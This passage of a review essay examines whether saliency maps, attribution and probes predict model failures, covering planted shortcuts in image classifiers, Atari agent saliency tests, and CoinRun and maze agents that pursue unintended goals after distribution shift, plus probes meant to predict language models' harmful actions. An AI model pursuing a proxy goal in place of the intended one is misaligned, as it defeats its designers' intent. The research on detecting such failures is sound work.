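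They then tested real methods on two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, with a small square, a stripe or random noise as the planted signal. With heat maps from Integrated Gradients, the reader was right 72% to 83% of the time on flat shapes and at least 98% of the time on three-dimensional ones. With rankings of training examples, the reader was right 80% to 89% of the time on flat shapes and 68% to 87% on three-dimensional ones. A concept-based method did worst, at 71% to 74% on flat shapes and 57% to 72% on three-dimensional ones, but was still better than guessing.

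The reader did well even on pictures that had no planted signal and belonged to classes the signal had never marked. On the three-dimensional shapes, it classified heat maps of such pictures almost perfectly, although Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in the maps that would let a person identify the faulty model.

The two papers' findings are compatible, although their titles suggest a contradiction. Adebayo and colleagues found that people who did not know the signal could not reject the faulty models. Cardozo and colleagues found that a program could tell the models apart after training on labeled explanations from 140 models, half of which relied on the same signal used in the test. An engineer with one suspect network could build such a program only by guessing the shortcut and training many networks to use it, and by then the shortcut would no longer be unknown in any useful sense.

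The reader also answers only "spurious" or "normal". This doesn't identify the signal, so it can't be used to predict which change will break the model. The result does show that faulty models leave traces in their explanations, and later researchers have looked for ways to detect those traces without a library of known cases.

### False alarms in newer tests

Tests from 2025 and 2026 added to the evidence that heat maps give false alarms, while automatic searches have made some progress in finding unknown shortcuts.

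Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it didn't help distinguish them. In the third, the training images had no watermark. The networks in the first group learned the shortcut. Their score for ranking dogs above cats fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became equally common on both animals.

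The researchers added the watermark to test pictures and applied five attribution methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation with the settings Lapuschkin and colleagues had used to find the horse tag. The maps gave the marked area about twice the average importance however the network had been trained. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that importance, while whether the watermark had been a clue or a distraction in training explained 2% to 3%. The marked area received the most importance in maps of networks trained without watermarks. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use a network, produced similar maps.

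Clark and colleagues argue that earlier successes, including the horse tag, should be re-examined, because a tag stands out in a picture whether or not a model uses it. This objection is weaker for the horse tag than for most other cases, because a second classifier's maps did not highlight the tag and tests with edited pictures confirmed the shortcut. A highlighted tag is a reason to run such tests, but it does not show on its own that the model uses the tag.

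*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, reports a more encouraging result for pictures without the planted marker. Its model was trained on pictures in which a white square in the corner meant "automobile". The model was right on 98% of test pictures with the square and 63% of those without it. On pictures without the square, the brightest point of the heat map fell in the empty corner 56% of the time for a plain saliency map and 92% of the time for Grad-CAM, which builds a coarser map from the network's internal layers.

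A user who saw Grad-CAM highlight an empty corner in image after image would have good reason to be suspicious, even without having seen the marker. The cause-for-concern measure was meant to represent this situation, but Adebayo and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM. A square that always sits in the same place is also about the easiest shortcut to find this way. A blur or a change of lighting would be harder to find because it leaves no empty corner to highlight.

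### Searching for a shortcut nobody has named

In the newer searches for shortcuts, software proposes candidates and a person judges them. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) starts with a trained classifier and labelled pictures, but no information about possible shortcuts. Its software breaks the network's internal states into about ten recurring concepts and shows the image patches that activate each one most. For each picture the network got wrong, it then nudges the internal state towards the right answer. If the network missed a waterbird because the bird was standing on land, the nudge tends to activate a concept such as "sea".

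The score of concept k for a class is

S = ½ (E_FN + E_FP),

where E_FN is the net share of missed members of the class for which the nudge switches the concept on, and E_FP is the net share of wrongly included pictures for which it switches the concept off. If "sea" comes on for 70% of the missed waterbirds and goes off for 50% of the landbirds mistaken for waterbirds, its score is 0.6. The team treats anything above 0.55 as a likely shortcut.

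On Waterbirds, a standard test in which 95% of the training birds appear on a matching background, the concepts above this threshold were mostly background. When the team suppressed them inside the network, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 45.9% to 63.8%. Suppressing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%, so the selected concepts contributed to the errors.

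The method worked less well on photographs of celebrities, where the planted shortcut linked blond hair to gender. It found concepts for the length and shape of hair, which overlap only partly with gender. Vitry and colleagues suggest that the visual signs of gender are spread over too much of the face for small patches to capture.

The method also works only if the network makes mistakes. If it makes few errors on the available pictures, they recommend using stress tests or shifted data to produce some. The method is therefore better at diagnosing a failure that has begun to show than at predicting one before any errors appear. Someone who looked through the same misclassified waterbirds without the method might also have noticed that many were standing on land.

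Spectral relevance analysis, the heat-map grouping method that separated the four kinds of horse map, has trouble for a related reason. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested it on sets of only 1,000 pictures in which the misleading cue matched the class up to 98% of the time, leaving as few as ten pictures in a group that broke the pattern. The method struggled with this imbalance and with complex cues such as gender, which a network pieces together from many small features. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports more hopeful results from summarising heat maps by named regions of the picture. This approach detected shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of pictures, but it depends on software that can outline the misleading object.

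Results outside pure image classification are similar. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five misleading sounds, and the models learned four of them as shortcuts. The paper's method described three of the four clearly, but described the fourth, wind, only as "a continuous sound". It raised no false alarms. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) describes a method for classifiers that use both images and text. It flags predictions that rely unusually heavily on one of the two. It caught every case with a shortcut in the image and 73.8% of those with a shortcut in the text, also without false alarms. However, the test sets were small, and the method can flag a shortcut only once it is present in an input.

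Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into many features that are easier to interpret, have shown promise when the misleading feature is simple but often fail on out-of-distribution data, according to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. *ConceptScope* (2025) applies them to the training images instead of the classifier, and beat earlier methods at identifying the background or other cue that went with each class.

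### A tester that needs no explanation

Automated testing may be the strongest competitor to explanation methods. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, gave a language model tools to query an image classifier and to generate and edit pictures. The agent proposes a cue that the classifier may rely on, tests the proposal and writes down a conclusion. It then requests new pictures that should score high or low if the conclusion is right. If the classifier's scores do not match, the agent revises its proposal and starts again. It uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs, yet it names a cue and makes a prediction that someone can check, as an explanation is supposed to do.

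The team tested the agent on 130 models with a built-in reliance, such as a bird detector that responds less strongly when there is no beach. They built each model by combining an ordinary object detector with a second detector that lowers the score when the chosen attribute is missing, so the models were not trained to take shortcuts. To grade a conclusion, they generated ten pictures that should score high if it was correct and ten that should score low, and counted how many scored as expected. The agent's grades rose with each round of revision and approached those of the true description. It beat an agent that never checked its conclusions, and even the best of ten such agents. On YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, it found that crosswalks helped the model detect pedestrians. An obvious next test is whether YOLOv8 detects pedestrians less well on roads without crosswalks.

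The agent did worse on shortcuts that run against common associations, such as an apron detector that prefers men. Li and colleagues think this is because the language model's expectations narrow its guesses. The agent also depends on an image generator that can draw the relevant change. When a classifier needed two attributes at once, the agent identified both in 80% of cases. When either attribute was enough, it identified both in only 20%, probably because it stopped looking after finding the first.

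## Saliency maps of Atari agents, tested by changing the game

An image classifier gives one answer per picture, but a game-playing agent makes thousands of linked choices, so people looking at an agent's saliency map are tempted to tell a story about its strategy, such as "it is aiming for the gap in the wall". In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) studied agents that played Atari 2600 video games, a common benchmark in reinforcement learning. They turned several of these stories into predictions and tested them by changing the game.

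### How a map becomes a story

An Atari agent's network takes in the screen and gives each joystick action a score. Many networks also estimate how much reward will follow. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps of these outputs hard to read and blurred small patches of the screen instead. The importance of a patch is

S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²,

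where I is the original screen, I′ is the screen with the patch blurred, and π is the list of action scores. Suppose an agent scores left, stay and right at 2, 1 and 0. If blurring the ball changes the scores to 1, 1 and 1, then S = ½(1 + 0 + 1) = 1. Repeating this across the screen gives a map for the actions, and a similar calculation gives one for the estimated reward. A third method, object saliency, covers whole objects with the background colour.

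S does not depend on the direction of the change. If blurring the ball had changed the scores to 3, 1 and −1, S would also be 1, although the blur would have strengthened the preference for left instead of removing it. In both cases the map shows that the ball affects the scores, but not how it affects them.

Researchers fill this gap by watching the agent play. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Strong agents often clear a narrow tunnel so that the ball can get behind the wall and destroy many bricks from above. Greydanus and colleagues saw the reward map light up at the far left of the wall and stay bright for 70 frames, and concluded that the agent had entered a "tunneling mode". From maps of a Pong agent, they inferred that it had overfitted to its opponent and was not robust. This inference is close to an advance prediction, since it implies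 that the agent would do worse against a different opponent.

### Forty-six claims and three experiments

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods for agents. Eleven of them used maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, and made 46 claims between them. In all 46, the papers took bright regions to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only three of the 46 claims came with an experiment, and the claim about the Pong agent did not.

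The three experiments supported the claims they tested. Two came from Annasamy and Sycara, whose maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions in the maze. They added an extra pellet beside a familiar path, and the agent went past without eating it. Their Space Invaders agent tended to shoot from the far left, which worked on the usual triangle of enemy ships. When they inverted the triangle, the agent repeated the strategy and failed to clear the ships. In the third experiment, visualisations suggested that an agent playing a submarine game had not learned to surface for oxygen, and in play it mostly died of suffocation.

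Other claims were impossible to test as worded. One paper described a diver that the agent "misunderstood as an enemy", and Atrey and colleagues ask what observation could refute that claim. A testable version might say that the agent fires at divers as often as at enemies. Researchers still infer agents' strategies from saliency maps. For example, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) interprets them as showing distinct phases in an agent's decision-making.

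### Turning a map into a prediction

Atrey and colleagues propose a standard form for claims based on saliency maps: a set of objects is salient, which implies that the agent has learned a particular representation, which results in a particular behaviour. In Breakout, for example, the claim might be that salient bricks imply the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and that it therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel. The researcher then looks for a change to the game that should make no difference if the claim is true. Shifting the whole wall sideways leaves the tunnel intact, so the map should still highlight it.

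Making this change requires control over the game itself, so the team used ToyBox, a set of rebuilt Atari games that Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) describe in *Toybox*. A researcher can pause a game, edit its internal state and resume play. After an edit, the game redraws the screen by its usual rules, whereas blurring a patch produces a screen the game would never draw.

The edit also has to leave other relevant features of the game unchanged. For example, moving the player also changes its distance from every enemy, so a researcher could not tell which change the network had responded to.

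The team trained agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. They watched the agents play with saliency maps overlaid, chose three hypotheses, and measured the average saliency in a box around the relevant objects before and after each edit to the game.

### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

When Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall to the left, the tunnel became less salient, and when they shifted it to the right, the tunnel became more salient. The paddle's position on the right might have explained the difference, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the left, but the original saliency pattern still did not reappear around the tunnel. The tunnel's saliency depended on its position, so the original map was poor evidence that the agent could recognise tunnels in general.

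However, the experiment tested a prediction about the map and did not measure whether the agent aimed at the tunnel. Tosch and colleagues tested that directly, without maps, on an agent trained with a different algorithm. They cleared a column of the wall except for one brick and timed how long the agent took to remove it, then repeated this for every brick. They expected an agent that could build tunnels to show a symmetrical pattern across the wall. Instead, the agent hit the ball to predictable places whatever the wall looked like. It cleared one column near the centre very quickly and the column to its left more slowly, and took a similar, longer time to clear most other bricks.

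### Changing the score and the enemies in Amidar

In Amidar, the player has to cover every passage while avoiding enemies. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player. The game runs the same way every time, so the agent might have been using the score to tell how far along its route it was. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways: they reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000.

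All four changes to the game affected the agent's rewards to different degrees, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 for object maps and from −0.10 to −0.02 for blur-based maps. The researchers conclude that saliency does not determine the agent's behaviour.

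As a test of predicting failure, this result is more favourable to the maps than that conclusion suggests. The maps highlighted the score, which a human player would hardly need, and tampering with it did harm the agent. The unchanged saliency is also unsurprising, because an agent that relies on the score will keep relying on it when the score is wrong. Similarly, a map for the delivery robot would highlight the yellow line before and after the repainting. But the maps did not show which kind of tampering would do the most damage.

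A saliency map can highlight the game's score even when the agent doesn't use it to choose actions. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared five methods in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, using agents whose outputs combine the value of the current position with the value of each action. Four of the methods regularly highlighted the score, which is a good clue to how well the game is going. The fifth, SARFA, isolates the effect on the chosen action, and it didn't highlight the score in any of the maps they inspected. If the score affects only the agent's estimate of the position's value, changing it may do little harm.

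The third hypothesis was that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies, because they seemed brighter than distant ones on the saliency maps. In ordinary play, the correlations between distance and saliency for the five enemies ranged from −0.32 to −0.19 on the blur-based maps, so nearer enemies were slightly brighter. Object maps showed no consistent pattern. Atrey and colleagues then moved the enemies closer or farther away, and the correlations on the blur-based maps shrank to between −0.13 and 0.13. They report no correlation in either case, but there seems to be a weak one on the blur-based maps in ordinary play, which mostly disappeared when the enemies were moved. It may have come from something that varies with distance in ordinary play, such as an enemy's location in the maze.

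The test again did not show whether the agent avoids enemies, so Tosch and colleagues changed how the enemies moved. In training, the enemies had followed fixed loops. When the enemies started close to the player, the agent did surprisingly well because it jumped over them. Without jumps, it died quickly unless the enemies followed their training routes. The researchers suggest that agents had memorised these routes instead of learning to avoid enemies. They found this weakness from behaviour alone, and it indicates more specifically than the maps did which changes to the game would harm the agent's play.

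### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues still consider saliency maps useful for exploration, provided that other evidence supports the explanation. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, Greydanus and colleagues found that maps of a weak agent showed it was not tracking the ghosts. This led them to check the rewards, and they found that being caught by a ghost earned zero instead of a penalty.

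The researchers also tested whether the maps could reveal a shortcut. They trained agents to imitate an expert player. For some agents, added pixels at the top of the screen showed the expert's most likely action, while control agents saw random pixels there. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the maps highlighted the hints only for the agents that had learned to use them. When 31 students compared videos of two Breakout agents, 35.5% judged the control agent more robust, and this rose to 58.1% when the videos included saliency maps.

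An obvious test of these maps is to scramble the hint pixels. Comparing the agent's map with a control agent's gives stronger evidence than a single map would, because maps of image classifiers often highlight marks that the model ignores. Still, this shortcut is easy to notice because it is a strip of pixels outside the playing area.

Atrey and colleagues tested only feed-forward agents, which have no memory beyond the recent frames they receive as input. They warn that repeated edits would not work well with agents that have memory, because such agents could carry information from one edit to the next. Greydanus and colleagues used agents with memory, so the Breakout experiment does not directly refute their claim about a tunneling mode. Atrey and colleagues also tested only two games and one training method.

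Some problems are specific to one kind of map. Huber and colleagues found that randomising the network's output layer, which has the most direct influence on the choice of action, changed the original blur-based maps little. Measuring only the effect on the chosen action largely fixed this. They also hid the whole screen and uncovered the most salient pixels first, to see how quickly the network's original output returned. No method did well on every version of this test, and on one version random maps beat all five methods in two of the four games.

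### Newer tests of saliency in agents

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report a closer match between maps and failures. They trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms and added up the saliency that fell on each object. They then recoloured the bricks and measured the relative change in reward,

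Δr = (r_changed − r_original) / r_original.

A value of −1 means that the agent lost all its reward, and 0 means that the change had no effect.

| Algorithm | Usual score | Share of saliency on the bricks | Δr after recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | about 200 | about 60% | close to −1 |
| QR-DQN | about 400 | about 60% | close to −1 |
| A2C | about 400 | about 20% | about 0 |
| PPO | about 400 | about 20% | about 0 |

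No one could have predicted this from the ordinary scores, because QR-DQN scored as well as the two robust algorithms. Altering a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above had no measurable effect on any agent, so the two fragile algorithms were not simply sensitive to any visual change. Three other saliency methods also showed that DQN and QR-DQN relied heavily on the bricks.

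This is good evidence that saliency can indicate which agents a specific change will harm. But it covers only one change in one game, and Beylier and colleagues leave it to future work to predict robustness with these measurements. A tester could also have found the weakness by recolouring the bricks, without making any maps.

People do much worse when they have to infer an agent's goal from a saliency map. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained Ms. Pac-Man agents to pursue one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing lives quickly. They asked 100 people to identify the goal from different explanations. With SARFA maps, participants were right 22.5% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, and their most common answer was wrong for every goal. Videos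 of the agent's behaviour in similar situations from its training raised accuracy to 53.0%. The study did not test distribution shift, but people who cannot identify an agent's goal in familiar conditions will struggle to predict where it will go in new ones.

Testing agents directly, without first making a map, has also become easier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) introduced HackAtari, which edits the memory of the original games and includes more than 224 variations. They tested agents on variations of 17 games, most of them intended to be simpler than the originals, such as a road-crossing game with stopped cars. Every type of agent did worse overall on the variations. They also argue that importance maps do not explain an agent's reasoning, and cite Pong agents whose maps highlight the ball and both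 paddles but don't show how the agent uses the opponent's paddle.

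## CoinRun: an agent explained in 2020 and seen to fail in 2021

In the Atari experiments, the same researchers chose the claims and designed the edits that tested them, but for CoinRun, another video game, different teams did the two jobs. Jacob Hilton and colleagues published a detailed analysis of a CoinRun agent in 2020. A year later, a separate team moved one object in the game, and agents of this kind, including the one Hilton's team had analysed, pursued the wrong goal. Nobody planned the two studies as a test of explanation methods, but they form a natural experiment because the explanation was public before anyone tried the shift.

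### What the 2020 analysis found

CoinRun is a platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, jumps over lava, enemies and buzzsaws, and earns its only reward by touching a coin at the far right. A program generates new levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorizing them. Hilton's agent failed only about 1 in 200 levels. Its network takes in a small image of the game and outputs a policy, which gives each action a probability, and a value function, which estimates the agent's chance of reaching the coin, with a slight discount for delay.

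Hilton and colleagues wanted to know which objects raised or lowered the value. An ordinary saliency map credits pixels, but they credited the activity of a hidden layer in the middle of the network, which seemed to recognise objects. If A(x) is that layer's activity for picture x, and F is the rest of the computation, the value is V(x) = F(A(x)), and the attribution is

A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα,

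where ⊙ multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry. This is Integrated Gradients, one of the methods Adebayo and colleagues tested on images, with a silent layer as the reference instead of a blank picture. The shares add up to V(x) − F(0). If the value is 0.95 and would be 0.60 with the layer silent, the method divides 0.35 among the units. Positive shares are good news for the agent and negative ones are bad news.

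This still leaves too many numbers to read, so the team computed attributions for a few thousand pictures and simplified them with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers as the sum of a few recurring patterns. They labelled each pattern, for example "coin" or "buzzsaw obstacle", after looking at the pictures that activated it most. Coins usually had positive attribution and enemies negative. The labels also helped to explain odd moments in play, such as when the value rose from 95% to 98% for a single frame because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background resembled a coin.

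To test the labels, Hilton and colleagues edited the network. If v is the direction of a feature in the layer's activity, the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes whatever lies along v and leaves the rest. They built P into the next layer's weights, which should blind the agent to that feature alone, and ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the share of levels the agent failed, by cause.

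| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to left-moving enemies | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, buzzsaws invisible in the game | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The labels correctly predicted what each edited agent would run into. The smaller rise for right-moving enemies is unsurprising because enemies can turn round. The last row shows that the account was incomplete. Making buzzsaws invisible caused far more failures than the edit did, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them.

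This evidence is stronger than the evidence for almost any of the Atari claims. However, the team changed the network and left the game as it was, and they blinded the agent only to hazards. They reported no results for blinding it to the coin.

### Moving the coin

Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained their own agents on 100,000 ordinary levels for *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an early version of the goal misgeneralization study. They then tested the agents with the coin in random, reachable places. The agents dodged obstacles as well as before but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, unless they bumped into the coin by accident. The model that Hilton and colleagues had published behaved the same way when the team tested it.

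Agents that ignored the coin could still collect it, because it often lies on their way. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a similar agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that chose at random among three ways of moving right collected it in 55.50%. The researchers think the agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

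Small changes to where the coin appeared in training greatly reduced the failure. Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin in a random place in 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of levels. At 2%, the agents ran past the coin about a third as often as those that had only seen it at the end. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another team reproduced the failure and then removed it by scattering the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level. Agents trained this way collected coins anywhere in the level. An engineer who had suspected the problem could therefore have confirmed and fixed it with little work.

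### Looking inside again

The 2021 team applied the 2020 tools to levels with moved coins. The coin generally no longer received positive attribution. When they extracted new features from these levels, they found no single coin feature, but several features responded to coins together with something else, such as buzzsaws or coloured ground. They called these results somewhat inconclusive.

Hilton replied that the agent was undoubtedly best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he had several reservations about the new analysis. CoinRun has two versions, and the older one shows the agent's speed as grey squares in a corner of the image. The published model was trained on the older version, but the moved-coin levels came from the newer one, so the model faced a larger shift than the team realised.

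Hilton also pointed out that they had used the shifted levels both to choose the features and to measure their attribution, so a coin feature with weakened attribution might have dropped out of the selection. He suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and then measuring them on the shifted ones. If the coin feature did turn out weaker, the network might be detecting moved coins less well, or detecting them but giving them less weight. He expected a mixture of the two. Finally, the pictures used for labelling are the most extreme examples, so a feature that responds only slightly to coins could still have coins in most of its pictures. The same problem applies to the 2020 labels, and Hilton named one of his own features as an example.

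In the 2022 version of their study, Koch and colleagues compared the value function's output on 950 pictures from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. This simpler comparison was more informative than gradient maps of the same output. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, but the researchers could not tell from them whether the coin mattered a little or not at all.

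They then made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it, although its value function peaked just before the wall, where the coin used to be. An agent that followed that value function would have stopped there or come back, so the policy had learned to move right even though the value function had learned to favour the wall.

### Why the analysis gave no warning

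In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so no one could tell from ordinary levels which of the two the agent was following. Hilton and colleagues had noticed that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, and that a network could divide the credit between them in different ways. If the value should rise by 2% when the end comes into view, the network might add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. They offered this as a reason why attributions sometimes had an unexpected sign. It is also a reason to doubt that positive attribution to the coin means the agent is pursuing it.

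The pictures of the coin feature contained another clue. Their left half was mostly blank, because the agent always appears in the centre of the screen and no coin had ever appeared to its left. Someone looking for untested situations could have asked what the agent would do if a coin appeared there.

The editing method might have shown whether the coin was guiding the agent without any new levels. If the agent had still finished its levels after being blinded to the coin, that would have been good evidence that the coin was not guiding it. Erasing the coin from the picture would have been a cruder version of the same test, but one that required no knowledge of the network.

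The published examples also mainly explained the value function, which helps train the policy but does not choose the actions. The value function and the policy can imply different behavior, as they did at the permeable wall. Even a perfect account of the value function would have led to the wrong prediction that the agent would stop at the wall.

Nobody had asked Hilton and colleagues to predict the agent's failures, and they did not try, so it would be unfair to count the case as a wrong prediction. They used their tools to explain failures they had already seen, and they listed the relation between interpretable features and generalisation among their open questions. Their main hypothesis even suggests where the agent was weak. They proposed that interpretable features arise only at levels of abstraction where the training data are diverse. CoinRun varied the layout of its game levels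 but always put the coin at the end, so the hypothesis gave little reason to expect the agent to have a concept of the coin independent of its position.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls it difficult, and arguably impossible, to predict a model's behaviour accurately in new situations without understanding its internals. CoinRun is a small counterexample, because the rules of the game were enough to suggest moving the coin, and a few trials then showed which way the agent would go. Later work on the game has not always tested agents under such changes. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares five CoinRun agents using heat maps and other tools, but in a single environment, and leaves other settings to future work.

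### Does the agent represent the coin at all?

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent hand control to a second agent, trained on levels with moved coins, whenever the first agent was uncertain which action to take. The first agent asked for help mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin itself, although a coin in the middle of a level should at least have looked unusual to an agent that had only seen coins at the end.

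The team next tried an anomaly detector that used the network's second-to-last layer. It triggered requests for help throughout the level, but these were unrelated to when the coin came into view. Neither approach did better than requesting help at random.

To see how much better a method could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two further helpers directly on levels with moved coins. One received the game picture and the other only the first agent's internal state. The helper with the picture called in the second agent 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper with the internal state did so 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. This helper seemed to base its decisions on ledges, where many of the coins lay.

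Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. The evidence is suggestive but indirect, since a helper may not use all the information in its input, particularly if ledges are easier to use. A classifier trained only to detect the coin from the internal state would test this more directly. Their result is also compatible with the 2020 coin feature, which came from a middle layer of a different network. A network could detect coins early on and discard the information before choosing an action.

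If they are right, the most useful explanation would have been a list of what the last layers represent, which would not have included the coin. Attribution methods are poorly suited to showing that something is missing, because they divide credit among the things a network does respond to.

### The same training with another random seed

An explanation that is correct for one agent may not hold for another. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. When given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a smaller maze to find out what caused this choice.

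They first trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed. Most preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as before, though several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many chose it over the yellow gem. Neither a preference for yellow objects nor a general preference for shape could explain that.

Their explanation depends on how the network receives a picture, as three separate grids of red, green and blue. Yellow consists of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line in either grid, and training gives it no reason to prefer one. An agent that relies on the green grid will detect a green line but may miss a red one.

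If this account is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red line should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line, because the gem contains green and the red line does not. On plain black backgrounds, the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a closer fit, and one agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the gem, so some agents had probably learned something about shape as well. Still, the researchers predicted one choice from another by reasoning about the input and watching behaviour, without examining the network's internals.

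They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, again changing only the seed. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Studying any of the other 511 would have given an analyst no reason to expect this preference. They warn that an explanation may be true of one trained copy of a model but false after retraining.

### Reading a goal from an agent's internals

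Researchers have since tried to find an agent's goal inside its network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied another of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which had learned to reach cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

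In a middle layer, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. To check that these channels influenced the agent's moves, the team replaced their activity with activity recorded in other mazes. When the cheese had been somewhere else in the other maze, this changed the agent's most likely move at the point where the two routes split in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese had been in the same place. Raising a single activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the agent towards a spot the researchers chose. Moving the cheese itself worked even better, so the network must have had other cheese-seeking mechanisms that the team had not found.

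That is a much closer look at a goal than anyone had managed with CoinRun, but Mini and colleagues did not use it to predict whether the agent would choose the cheese or the corner. They used three distances measured in the maze, such as the number of steps to the cheese. Predictions from these distances were right 82.4% of the time, against 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The predictions were based on behavioural statistics that the team had collected from about 5,000 mazes after the shift.

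Newer studies train small classifiers, called probes, to read goals from a model's internal activity. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), probes identified a simulated agent's current subgoal about 50% of the time from a network's deeper layers, compared with 30% from earlier layers. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes probes that recover a rough map of a grid world, including the goal's location, from a language model navigating it. Such a map could help distinguish an agent that has the right goal but is mistaken about its surroundings from one that is pursuing a different goal.

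*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that probing assumes researchers can list the possible goals beforehand. In CoinRun, anyone who had thought to list "end of the level" beside "coin" would already have known which test to run. A probe may also detect the agent's situation but not what it is about to do. Fomin, David and LeVi, in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, report three negative results of this kind for methods meant to predict language models' harmful actions. The attributions for CoinRun's value function had a similar weakness.

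Language models can now predict the behavior of some small networks from their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) alone. In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026), a model had to state what small game-playing networks would do after each of 15 histories of an opponent's moves, and it got all 15 actions right in 34 of 36 replies. However, anyone with the weights could get the same answers by running such a small network on all 15 histories.

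Reading larger networks gives less specific results. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Claude identified the Atari game a network had learned to play for three games out of four, mainly from which actions the network distinguished and which parts of the game's memory it weighted most. With CoinRun, everyone already knew the game but needed to know which of two goals the agent had learned.

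The clearest advance prediction came from an agent built to be readable. SYMPOL, a method in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), trains a decision tree as the policy, so the tree can't misrepresent a hidden network. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The researchers could see from the tree that the agent had learned to solve only this layout, not to reach the goal in general. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. This is arguably a failure of capability, since the agent did not competently reach the wrong place. The environment was designed to expose this weakness, and a few trials with a moved goal would have revealed it just as well. But the tree contains every test the policy makes, so a reader can notice that it never tests for the goal's position. A similar gap was much harder to notice in a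 coloured map of CoinRun.

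## Pong: a decision tree reveals that agents follow the opponent's paddle

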